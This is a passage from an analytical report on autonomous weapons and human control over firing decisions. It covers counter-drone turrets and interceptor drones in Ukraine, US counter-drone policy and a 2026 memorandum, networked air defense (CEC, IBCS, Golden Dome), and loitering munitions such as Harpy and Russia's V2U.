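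Against attack drones, the turret meets the conditions on target, purpose and area. Operators usually have time to approve a shot at a Shahed in clear weather, but they may not if a jet-powered drone approaches in fog. They can stop the gun, but they need a communications link to do so, whereas a ship's crew can reach the gun itself.

### Interceptor drones that home by themselves

An interceptor drone chases an attacking drone and destroys it in the air. In Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, claims that a new system automates 95 percent of this process and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets, selects one and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognizes it and locks on.

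Fedorov did not explain how the 95 percent was measured. The figure is also weak evidence about human control, because the decision to attack may be a very small part of the work but the most important one.

UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами* relays a New York Times account of a demonstration of another interceptor, the P1-Sun Long. The manufacturer, SkyFall, trained the interceptor's software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. In the demonstration, the software spotted a decoy Shahed long before the pilot did, and a person only had to confirm the attack. This shows that the software can find a target faster than a pilot, but a demonstration with one decoy can't show how often it would choose the wrong target in a crowded sky.

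The combat evidence is no better. Libertad Digital's *La revolución silenciosa de Ucrania* (2026) found no independent data on interception rates or on how well the 95 percent system works under Russian jamming. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* also found no public technical evaluation.

Waiting for approval delays an interceptor only slightly. If it flies at 80 m/s and starts 3 km behind a Shahed, it closes at 30 m/s and needs 100 seconds to catch up, so a five-second approval hardly matters. The same interceptor would never catch a jet-powered drone from behind. The Kyiv Independent reports that most existing interceptors are too slow for these drones, but Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that a newer model has shot some down.

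The greater risk comes after the operator approves a target, when the interceptor's software has to find that target again. If it loses the Shahed in cloud, it could lock onto something else, as a Patriot interceptor did in 2003 when it hit a Navy F/A-18. TechRadar mentions decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones as possible sources of confusion.

An operator who saw the mistake could call off the attack only if the radio link still worked, so these interceptors meet the condition on stopping the weapon only while it does. But homing is useful partly because it can continue when jamming cuts that link. The interceptors meet the conditions on target and purpose but usually not the one on time, and they can cover a wider area than a gun.

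### Bases beside civilian air traffic

Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in 2022, so its gunners have had far fewer civilian aircraft to avoid. They still have to avoid friendly fighters, which Ihnat told AFP are the main defense against jet-powered drones and often use cannons because missiles are scarce. A fighter close behind a drone creates nearly the same problem as the target-towing aircraft that Yūgiri shot down, because in both cases a friendly plane is flying near the intended target.

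American bases have to defend themselves near ordinary air traffic. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 1,600 feet of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day, according to The News International's *US military accidentally shoots down border protection drone with high-energy laser*.

In February 2026, the U.S. military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that CBP had not told the Pentagon it would be flying there, and that the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon mistaken for a cartel's drone.

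Nothing in these accounts suggests that the laser fired automatically. Better recognition might have spared the balloon, but not the CBP drone, which was in fact a drone. The crew needed to know whose drone it was, and they could have learned that from a shared flight schedule.

Nobody was hurt, and the lower risk of killing someone by mistake is an important difference from earlier cases. In the threshold used for USS Stark, F / (F + M), F is the harm from shooting at something friendly. If only deaths count and the target is certainly unmanned, F is close to zero, so even a small chance of a deadly attack justifies firing. The remaining danger is to people near the target or beyond it. Jammers can affect them too, by disrupting the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

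American policy has widened what counts as defense. Under guidance signed in December 2025, commanders may act beyond a base's fence, and unauthorized surveillance counts as a threat. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), adds that the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Shooting down a drone that is only watching a base stretches the condition that the purpose be defense against an attack. Loose criteria also work better for a commander judging each case than for a machine, which needs exact limits in advance.

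### The 2026 counter-drone memorandum

On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to get counter-drone systems to American forces faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

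The memorandum also shortens reviews. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Executive Gov reports that officials must also use relevant approvals and test results from other agencies, and must issue temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

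None of this authorizes automatic fire. According to the department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum does not change any rules on operational use or permit compromises to public safety.

It could still affect how carefully officials examine learned recognition. Phalanx's rule about motion stays the same until someone changes it, but developers may retrain a camera's software every few weeks as the enemy changes its drones. Each new version could make different mistakes, so it's important whether retraining counts as a "material change", which is unclear from the public summaries. Error rates also depend on local birds and air traffic, so a system that tests as safe in the desert may not be safe beside an airport. If officials treated the airport as a different use, the system would need a new review.

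An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work. The public summaries mention no similar requirement for approvals. This makes sense if needless delay was the main problem, but it also makes approving a request easier than refusing it when the case is doubtful.

A corrected copy dated November 5 kept this approach. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the corrected copy tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrections were administrative, removing references to a particular deputy general counsel and sending completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead.

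A separate agreement between five departments, announced on November 9, provides a partial check. The Federal Aviation Administration will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. The departments have not published the agreement, so it is hard to judge how much power it gives the agency to stop an unsafe system.

### Minutes for each drone, hundreds of drones

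Human operators can approve every target in a large raid if there are enough of them and each drone stays in range for longer than one approval takes. Suppose that 20 Shaheds reach the same turrets together, each stays in range for 40 seconds, and an approval takes 5 seconds. One operator can approve eight targets, so three operators are enough. If the drones are jet-powered and stay in range for 14 seconds, each operator can approve only two, and the defenders need ten operators. In fog, the defenders have only 3.6 seconds to respond to the jet-powered drones, which is too short for even one approval, so adding operators does not help.

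Only the last of these cases clearly meets the time condition. In the others, defenders have too few staff, a problem they can also reduce by starting approvals earlier. A Shahed takes more than an hour to cross 200 km of defended territory, so people could approve it as a target well before it reaches a gun. The gun may also limit the defense more than the approvals do, since a turret that fires for five seconds at each drone can engage only eight in 40 seconds, however quickly people approve them.

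Staff shortages are still a problem. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month but regards the lack of trained operators as its main constraint. Its rivals in the 95 percent project hope to let one person supervise several interceptions. Faster drones add to the pressure, and Katola reports that they can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Late detection probably contributes, because speed alone would explain a tenfold cut only if the drones flew ten times as fast as a Shahed, which would make them supersonic.

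Automatic approval would also solve only part of the problem. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine deploys AI turrets against record Russian drone attacks* reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell from over 95 percent to 84 percent, so the share of drones that got through more than tripled. Ukrainian sources blamed concentrated swarms and drones flying higher. Faster approval might help against the swarms, but a machine gun can't reach a drone at 4,300 meters.

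The condition on targets is easier to meet than with Aegis or Patriot, because attack drones have no one aboard and the purpose is plainly defensive when they are heading for a city. The condition on duration is harder to meet. An Aegis captain can reserve Auto-Special for a few minutes of heavy attack, but drone raids can last for hours and resume the next night. A turret left in automatic mode throughout would spend much of that time covering airspace shared with the fighters hunting the same drones.

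## Networked air defense: firing on another unit's radar data

In a networked air defense, a launcher can use another radar's measurements to fire at a target that its own radar has never detected. The US Navy does this with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which links ships and aircraft. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers on land, and its supporters sum up the aim as "any sensor, best shooter". Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense, would extend this approach into orbit.

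Networked systems mostly serve area defense, though they can also send radar data to the short-range weapons that defend a single ship or base. A lone gun's short range limits both what it can protect and what it can hit by mistake. Networking extends the area that a defense can protect, but also the area in which it can hit something by mistake.

### From a shared measurement to a launch

With older data links, each ship calculates an aircraft's track and sends the result to the others. CEC sends the measurements themselves, and every ship calculates the track from everyone's data. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, describes how this works. According to a 2018 note to Bath (2002), more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units had CEC.

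Each unit transmits the distance, bearing and elevation of its radar contacts, along with any IFF replies. The software first corrects for differences in how the radars are aligned. This matters because a radar that points half a degree off places an aircraft 60 km away more than 500 meters from its true position. The software then matches each measurement to a track and combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate radars. For two radars that report positions x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard formulas are

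combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If one radar puts an aircraft at 20,000 meters with an error of 100 meters, and another puts it at 20,100 meters with an error of 50 meters, the combined estimate is 20,080 meters with an error of about 45 meters. According to the U.S. Navy, every unit runs identical algorithms, so all crews should see the same tracks.

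The next step is to give the track an identity. An operator on one ship, the net control unit, can enter identification rules that the computers on all the other ships apply. The rules use IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and airways.

The same operator can also turn on rules that the software uses to recommend which unit should fire. Suppose two missiles approach two ships. Ship A can reach both missiles, and ship B can reach only the nearer one. If both crews fire at the nearer missile, the other gets through. Software that has data on what each ship can reach would recommend that B fire at the nearer missile and A at the farther one. With ten missiles and twenty launchers, there are about 10 trillion possible assignments, so a person can do little more than accept or reject the software's plan.

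Finally, the firing ship guides its interceptor with the other unit's radar data. The Standard Missile-2 homes on radar energy reflected from the target, so a ship still has to point a beam at the target in the last seconds. An interceptor that carries its own radar doesn't need that beam.

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes firing on remote data as "essentially transparent" to operators, who can work as if their own radar had found the target. They can call up a display of which sensors contribute to a track, but they have to remember to check it. The 1995 design only recommends engagements, but the ship's combat system treats remote data much like its own, so an active Auto-Special rule on an Aegis ship could presumably fire on a track that came entirely from other units. Whether the Navy allows this is not public.

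### A larger envelope and more time

Without a network, a ship can fire only at what its own radar detects. The ship's radar horizon for a sea-skimming missile is about 27 km by the formula given earlier, or 30 seconds of flight at 900 m/s. For a radar aircraft at 8,000 meters, the horizon for the same missile is about 377 km, or seven minutes of flight.

Suppose the ship's interceptors carry their own radar and average 1,000 m/s, and the captain wants to hit the missile 50 km from the ship. The interceptor takes 50 seconds to get there, and the missile covers 45 km in that time, so the ship has to launch when the missile is 95 km away. If the aircraft detects the missile at the aircraft's radar horizon, the crew has more than five minutes before launch. Radars rarely detect small missiles that far away, but detection at half that distance would still leave about 100 seconds.

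The network therefore weakens the strongest argument for automatic fire, the need for speed, in the situation where a lone ship most needs to fire automatically. The network doesn't help when the missile comes from a hidden launcher nearby, and a large raid can still use up the extra time. But a crew that gets a minute and a half of warning from a distant radar needs a reason other than speed to leave its weapons in automatic mode.

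Shared data also speed up the ship's own radar, which normally needs several contacts before it declares a track. If the network has already located the target, the radar can aim one powerful beam at that spot and accept a weaker echo. But this lower threshold also makes the radar more likely to detect something at that spot when the network's data are wrong.

### How one wrong identity spreads

In a hypothetical network, three batteries stand in a row, 100 km apart, each with interceptors that can reach 70 km. A radar at one end mistakes a returning friendly aircraft for a cruise missile, and the network passes the false identification to all three batteries.

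| | Lone gun | Three networked batteries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 2 km | 70 km from each battery |
| Area in which the error can kill | About 13 km² | About 41,000 km² |
| Time in danger for an aircraft flying straight through at 250 m/s | 16 seconds | 23 minutes |

Much of the difference comes from the interceptors' longer range, since one battery alone can already reach about 15,000 km². The network itself also contributes, because the other two batteries no longer judge the aircraft separately. However, people have 23 minutes to notice the mistake, while the gun's 16 seconds are too short for anyone to correct it.

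A false friendly identification can also spread across the network, and every launcher would then hold fire. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. An attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

Two radars can also turn one aircraft into two tracks. Suppose the software merges reports that lie within 300 meters of each other. The half-degree misalignment described above separates the two reports by more than 500 meters, so the aircraft appears twice. The software may attach the aircraft's IFF reply to only one of the tracks, so the other looks like an aircraft that doesn't reply, which identification rules often treat as evidence that it is hostile. Raising the limit to 1 km would merge the two tracks, but it could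 also merge an attack drone with the friendly fighter chasing it.

This kind of error has a long history. *Navy Interoperability*, from the American research organization CNA, describes how analysts record what each crew's screen showed during exercises and compare it with GPS data from the aircraft. Crews often see different identities or positions for the same aircraft without knowing it. The research helped lead to a better track-matching algorithm in the 1990s, which is now nearly universal in American and allied weapons. New problems appeared a decade later as ships used several data links at once and engineers interpreted the standard differently. Carla Barrett, one of the analysts, says the problem gets "bigger and bigger" as systems become more networked. She is describing the value of her own work, but her claim is plausible because each added system creates new ways for the data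 to conflict.

False tracks add up in a similar way. If each of 20 units produces one false track per 100 hours, a network that shares them all receives one every five hours. The quality score used on aircraft carriers, the log of the hours per false track, falls from 2 to 0.7. CEC's designers added another filtering stage because a rate that one ship could tolerate was often too high for the whole network.

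### What Gettysburg adds

USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in 2024 while its network was partly failing. According to the investigators' report, quoted by The War Zone, one of the ship's intermittent IFF faults was "not correlating with CEC", which probably means that the computer sometimes failed to connect a friendly aircraft's reply to its shared track. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the two jets Gettysburg fired at were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the crew wrongly trusted Link 16 as well as the faulty IFF.

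At about the time of the first shot, the group's lawyer, elsewhere in the carrier group, noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and Gettysburg launched its second missile during that time. The lawyer could see the correct identification on the network, but it was not clear who should act on it.

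The case shows that crews who rely on a shared picture need to know when part of it has stopped working, though it doesn't show that CEC caused the shootdown.

### When more sensors correct an error

Whether a network reduces mistakes depends on how it combines classifications from different radars. The table assumes that each of three radars correctly classifies 90 percent of missiles and misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It also assumes 41,000 friendly flights, the number the coalition flew over Iraq in 2003.

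| Rule for calling a track a missile | Friendly flights misidentified | Missiles recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radar decides alone | 41 | 90% |
| Any one of three radars is enough | About 120 | 99.9% |
| Two of three must agree, and their errors are independent | About 0.1 | 97% |
| Two of three must agree, but a fault on one flight in 2,000 misleads all three | About 20 | 97% |

Requiring two radars to agree is better in both respects than relying on one, as long as their errors are independent. A dead transponder removes most of this benefit because neither radar gets a reply. Such a failure probably contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003.

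CEC doesn't take a vote like this, because every ship applies the same rules to the same data. Agreement between two ships is therefore no more convincing than one ship's answer. CEC reduces errors mainly by improving the data. If a mountain or rough weather hides an aircraft from one radar, another can continue the track, and the aircraft keeps the identity it already had. Without the second radar, the aircraft might reappear as an unknown object. Another ship may also receive an IFF reply that the first one misses. These improvements help with the most common kind of doubt, a track that nobody has identified, but they help much less when a rule is wrong.

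Independent evidence of how well this works on Aegis ships is limited. In 2016, DOT&E recommended that the Navy complete a follow-on test of CEC with a newer version of Aegis. A later DOT&E report still lists a test on Aegis-equipped ships as unfinished, with completion expected in fiscal 2026.

### IBCS: tests and fielding

IBCS connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and smaller Sentinel radars through a network of relays. Soldiers in an engagement operations center watch the combined tracks and direct the launchers. A battery can therefore still fire if its radar breaks down or faces the wrong way. The person who approves a shot may be far from the launcher and so may know little about what is happening around it.

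According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the Army ran the initial operational test from August 2021 to October 2022, using simulations, live aircraft and three missile flight tests. The program received approval for full-rate production in April 2023. DOT&E judged the test adequate but classified its findings on effectiveness, and it told the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies it had found and demonstrate the fixes. Defense Daily reports a production contract worth up to $1.4 billion for as many as 160 systems.

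Soldiers intercepted two maneuvering cruise missiles on October 2, 2025, completing an Army follow-on test (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). A flight test that August was the first live firing with production hardware. That hardware is now going to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to a manufacturer's release in EDR Magazine (*Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test*, 2025). DOT&E expected tests in 2026 to be the first chance to put several new radars and launchers on the same network, partly to prepare for the defense of Guam.

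Flight tests like these show that a launcher can hit a target using another unit's data but, like the trials of Phalanx and Patriot, they are too few to reveal a rare error. If the network misidentified one friendly flight in 20,500, Patriot's rate in 2003, testers would need about 61,000 friendly flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Only simulation could supply that many, which makes DOT&E's repeated request for better simulation tools important. Defense Daily's *IBCS Completes Fourth Army Test* describes a five-week trial across more than 20 sites in three states, but such a trial mainly tests whether the network keeps working over long distances.

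### Which conditions a network weakens

A network most clearly weakens the condition that automatic fire be limited to a small area and a short time. An Aegis captain turns on automatic fire for one ship, while a commander who turned it on for a network would do so for every launcher connected to it. The network also has to keep running between attacks to be useful, so in practice only the permission to fire can be brief.

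Networking weakens the operator's power to stop a weapon, though less obviously. The crew beside a launcher can still switch it off, but another launcher may then receive the same target. Someone with authority over the whole network can stop all the launchers if the links work and that person knows something is wrong.

Whether networked defense meets the condition that the target be an object depends on shared identification, because CEC and IBCS both cover airspace that piloted aircraft use. The purpose remains defensive. Networks often don't meet the condition that there is no time for approval, which is desirable because early warning has given people time to decide.

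### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to protect the United States against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles with a network of satellites and interceptors. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, gives an official cost estimate of $185 billion. The program's most ambitious part is a layer of interceptors in orbit. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototypes and wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that the constellation doesn't yet exist. It may never be completed, since General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, warned in August that it would stop without new money from Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026).

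Guetlein said on September 14, 2026, that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further and argued that machines must make the decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, agree that a large attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot.

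The arithmetic supports them for large attacks but not for small ones. An orbital interceptor has the best chance of stopping a missile while the missile's engine is burning, which lasts a few minutes for a long-range missile. The table assumes that satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and that interceptors average 5 km per second. Halving each interceptor's reach roughly quadruples the number needed.

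| Engine burns for | Reach with no wait for approval | Reach after a 30-second approval | Extra interceptors needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 s | 975 km | 825 km | 40% |
| 180 s | 675 km | 525 km | 65% |
| 120 s | 375 km | 225 km | 180% |

Giving a person 30 seconds to decide is therefore possible but expensive, and much more expensive against faster-burning missiles. Those 30 seconds would also have to cover the whole attack. If 300 missiles are launched together, one operator has a tenth of a second for each, and so could approve a response to the raid but not to each target. Interceptors that attack later, while the warheads coast through space for up to about 20 minutes, leave far more time for approval.

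Guetlein plans to add automation as the threat grows. Gopalaswamy and Dant compare this to a slider and ask who moves it. In a surprise attack, people might not move it in time, because the first missiles could burn out within three minutes of launch. USS Stark had the same problem with a gun that its crew left in stand-by. Commanders would have to either leave the space layer in automatic mode in peacetime, when nearly every rocket it detects is carrying a satellite or flying a test, or accept that people might approve the first interceptions too late.

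It is also hard to tell what a rocket is for in its first minutes. Iron Dome can calculate where a rocket will land because the rocket's engine has stopped, but the landing point of a missile that is still accelerating can change. The rocket might even be carrying a crew to orbit, although most crewed launches are made public well in advance. The operators of an orbital layer would thus have no time to approve each target in a large raid. But in automatic mode the layer would cover much of the planet for as long as it stayed on, and its operators might have to fire before they knew that anyone was attacking.

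## Harpy: an attack weapon that chooses its own radar targets

Phalanx, Patriot and the other systems described so far fire at things that come toward them. Harpy, a small Israeli drone with a warhead, flies into enemy territory, searches for a radar and dives into it. No person approves the particular radar it hits. It is meant to destroy or silence the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, so that aircraft can pass more safely.

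SIPRI traces the weapon to the 1982 war in Lebanon, when Israel suppressed air defenses with decoy drones and missiles that home on radar emissions. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) first tested Harpy in 1989, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates its ability to find and destroy radars to the early 1990s. IAI claims more than 40 years of field experience in its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), which would put Harpy in service several years before its first test. Scharre and Horowitz list Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers and mention an allegation that China copied the design.

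### From launch to dive

A crew launches Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. According to SIPRI, it flies by satellite navigation or a preset route to the area where it may attack, then switches on a seeker that detects radar signals. The crew can enter rules beforehand that rank the targets, so that Harpy moves on to a second type of radar if it doesn't find the first. It carries about 32 kg of explosive. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

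Scharre and Horowitz give the original Harpy a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, which implies at least 2.7 hours in the air. Other published figures put the range at 200 km, perhaps because the weapon needs fuel left for circling. A later version, Harpy NG, can stay up for nine hours. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from IAI's American partner, gives the same endurance and says the weapon works without satellite navigation.

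A radar crew can often escape a homing missile by switching off their radar for a few minutes. Because Harpy has long endurance, they would have to keep the radar off for hours to escape one overhead. They can't guide their own missiles during that time, so Harpy can protect aircraft even if it doesn't hit anything.

### How it differs from HARM and Harop

HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, has a range of 90 km and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Scharre and Horowitz argue that this short flight keeps a person in charge of choosing the target. A HARM can't search, so a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind will almost certainly waste it.

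Once in flight, though, HARM is nearly as independent as Harpy. Lipton (2023) reports that crews generally can't recall homing munitions after firing them. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* adds that the radar might be on top of a school or hospital, and that nobody supervises the missile after launch. The two weapons differ mainly in how much time passes between the human judgment and the explosion. The table assumes a 1 percent chance each hour that the radar moves next to civilians or civilians move next to it.

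| Weapon | Time in the air | Distance a radar truck could drive at 40 km/h | Chance that civilians are now beside the radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 3 km | 0.08% |
| Original Harpy | 2.7 hours | 108 km | 2.7% |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 360 km | 8.6% |

Harop, a later IAI weapon, has a camera and a radio link to an operator, who can watch the target and call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. SIPRI found that Harop and Harpy NG each have an operator-controlled mode and a fully autonomous mode, and that the autonomous mode seems to be only for hunting radars. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with an operator in control throughout. The targets included artillery, air defenses and a bus full of volunteers. The original Harpy could not have found the bus, because buses don't emit radar signals.

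### What a radar signal leaves out

A radar's frequency, the number of pulses it sends each second and the length of each pulse together identify its type. Harpy's seeker compares the signals it receives with stored descriptions of these features. The real descriptions are secret, so the table uses an invented one.

| Property | Limits in the library | Enemy radar in open country | Same radar beside a hospital | Decoy transmitter | Airport radar |
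| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 2.95–3.05 GHz | 3.0: yes | 3.0: yes | 3.0: yes | 2.8: no |
| Pulses per second | 280–320 | 300: yes | 300: yes | 300: yes | 1,000: no |
| Pulse length | 5–7 microseconds | 6: yes | 6: yes | 6: yes | 1: no |

Harpy would ignore the airport radar but could attack any of the other three. More precise limits wouldn't help, because the signal contains no information about who is near the transmitter. The law of war requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians, and with Harpy, whoever plans the launch is the last person who can do so.

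A decoy usually just makes the attacker waste a weapon, but the defenders choose where to put it, and an explosion there can still hurt people. Civilian radars are at more risk when Harpy's target criteria are broad. Planners might broaden them to catch an enemy radar that changes frequency, but broad criteria can also match the wrong target, as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles did with a British Tornado. Harpy NG can detect signals from 0.8 to 18 GHz, a range that includes airport, weather and ship navigation radars, so its library of target signals has to exclude them.

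Friendly radars are a harder problem, because both sides may own the same model. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) identifies what appear to be leftover HAWK missiles, an American design that many countries have bought, among the Iranian air defenses that American forces struck in 2026. An entry for the HAWK's radar in Harpy's library would match that radar no matter which country owned it. Planners can keep Harpy's search area away from friendly units, but only if they know where those units will be several hours later.

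### One condition out of five

Harpy clearly meets only the condition that the target be an object, though its warhead can also kill the radar's crew. It is built to attack, it can search a wide area for hours, and operators have no way to watch or stop the original version.

Harpy also doesn't face the kind of deadline that a ship under missile attack does. A radar might transmit for only 30 seconds, but a prepared operator with a working link could approve a target in that time.

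The main difficulty is keeping that link. By the horizon formula given earlier, a Harpy 1,000 meters up loses its direct line to a 20-meter control antenna after about 150 km, less than a third of its stated range. A satellite or relay aircraft could extend the link, but the enemy could jam it. These are practical reasons for letting the weapon act alone, but they apply to almost any long-range attack weapon. The lack of time that justifies automatic fire from a ship's gun, by contrast, lasts only while a missile is on its way.

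### Earlier weapons that searched by themselves

In the 1980s, before Harpy, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for its own targets. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, though Scharre and Horowitz don't say why. One likely problem was that the missile could fly farther than the Navy could reliably locate ships. A missile that flies 450 km at 880 km/h takes about half an hour to arrive, and a warship doing 25 knots moves more than 20 km in that time, so the missile might find a merchant ship first.

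The United States also developed Tacit Rainbow, which circled in search of radars, and LOCAAS, which looked for tanks, but deployed neither. Germany and Britain canceled similar projects. SIPRI attributes the cancellations partly to cost and technical trouble and partly to controversy over letting machines choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it couldn't control at all times. Technical trouble was enough to end work on one German anti-radar drone in 1994, because its developers never produced a workable seeker.

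Navies kept a different kind of self-searching weapon for longer. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits underwater and releases a homing torpedo when its sensors detect a vessel. The American version, Captor, was meant to attack submarines. The United States has retired its encapsulated torpedo mines, but in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz still listed the PMK-2 as in service with Russia and China. Such a mine can wait far longer than a Harpy can fly, but it stays where the navy put it and can strike only within the torpedo's range. Scharre and Horowitz also note that the undersea environment is less cluttered and has fewer civilians.

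Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile shows that self-targeting attack weapons did not disappear. After checking an area for civilians and friendly forces, the crew firing it can assign it that area instead of a particular target. The missile then looks for armored vehicles and can reportedly reject cars, buses and buildings by their radar image, but it can't circle for hours as Harpy can. In 2017, SIPRI considered it the only guided munition in service that could select its own targets.

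### Precedent or exception

Harpy and Brimstone show that militaries automate attack as well as defense. Americans for Responsible Innovation tretags Harpy as proof that autonomy in weapons is decades old, and several countries bought it after ample time to consider the purchase. Its autonomy doesn't seem to have troubled governments much. When the United States objected in 2004 to an Israeli upgrade of China's Harpys, its stated worry was the threat to Taiwanese and American forces.

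The argument that militaries have shown restraint relies on the rarity of such weapons. SIPRI found only four types of loitering munition in service in 2017 that could complete an attack alone, all of them Israeli, and most loitering munitions still had a remote operator. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But rarity is imperfect evidence of restraint, because some of the canceled projects were also expensive or didn't work.

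Little can be concluded from the record of combat use. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure but names no battle. The Harop strikes of 2016 are better documented, but they involved an operator. Countries may have avoided the autonomous mode on principle or had little need for it. As Just Security argues, whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on whether its owner chooses to let it act alone, and outsiders usually can't see that choice.

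The evidence supports a narrower claim better than either reading: for several decades, militaries let aerial weapons search alone for hours almost only when the targets were radars. Even that limit is less secure with IAI's newer products. The Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, has a camera as well as a radar seeker, a range of 100 km and a 7 kg warhead. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of "targets of all types", including moving ones. It also recommends a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage, so IAI concedes that a person can notice things the seeker misses. A direct radio link is also practical at 100 km if the weapon flies at least 400 meters up.

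IAI now wants American customers. Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) describes the weapon's display at a US Army trade show that October, with the emphasis on operator control. Palladyne AI has since acquired exclusive rights to make and market Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States, Chomsky reports in *Palladyne AI and IAI partner to manufacture and market combat-proven loitering munitions*. The deal is not a purchase by the American military, so it doesn't show that the military has accepted the autonomous mode.

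### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U drone may go well beyond Harpy because it looks for targets with a camera. It carries up to 3 kg of explosive for 40 to 60 km, and a gasoline version can fly more than 100 km. Ukrainian intelligence dates the V2U's deployment to February 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says it is "likely" that Russia has used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

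The strongest evidence comes from wreckage. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators could use a Ukrainian SIM card to take manual control. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so after launch nobody could have approved their targets or stopped them.

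A missing modem doesn't prove that a drone chose its target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one. CSIS adds that the V2U carries an Nvidia processor and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for recognizing objects in images. This makes target selection feasible, but it isn't clear what the developers trained the drone to attack, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

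Reports of its behavior are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign of autonomous selection, but drones intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. CSIS also says the drones coordinate by recognizing markings on each other's wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images. The Institute for the Study of War was skeptical of both sides' AI drones in its June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, though the assessment predates the V2Us without modems.

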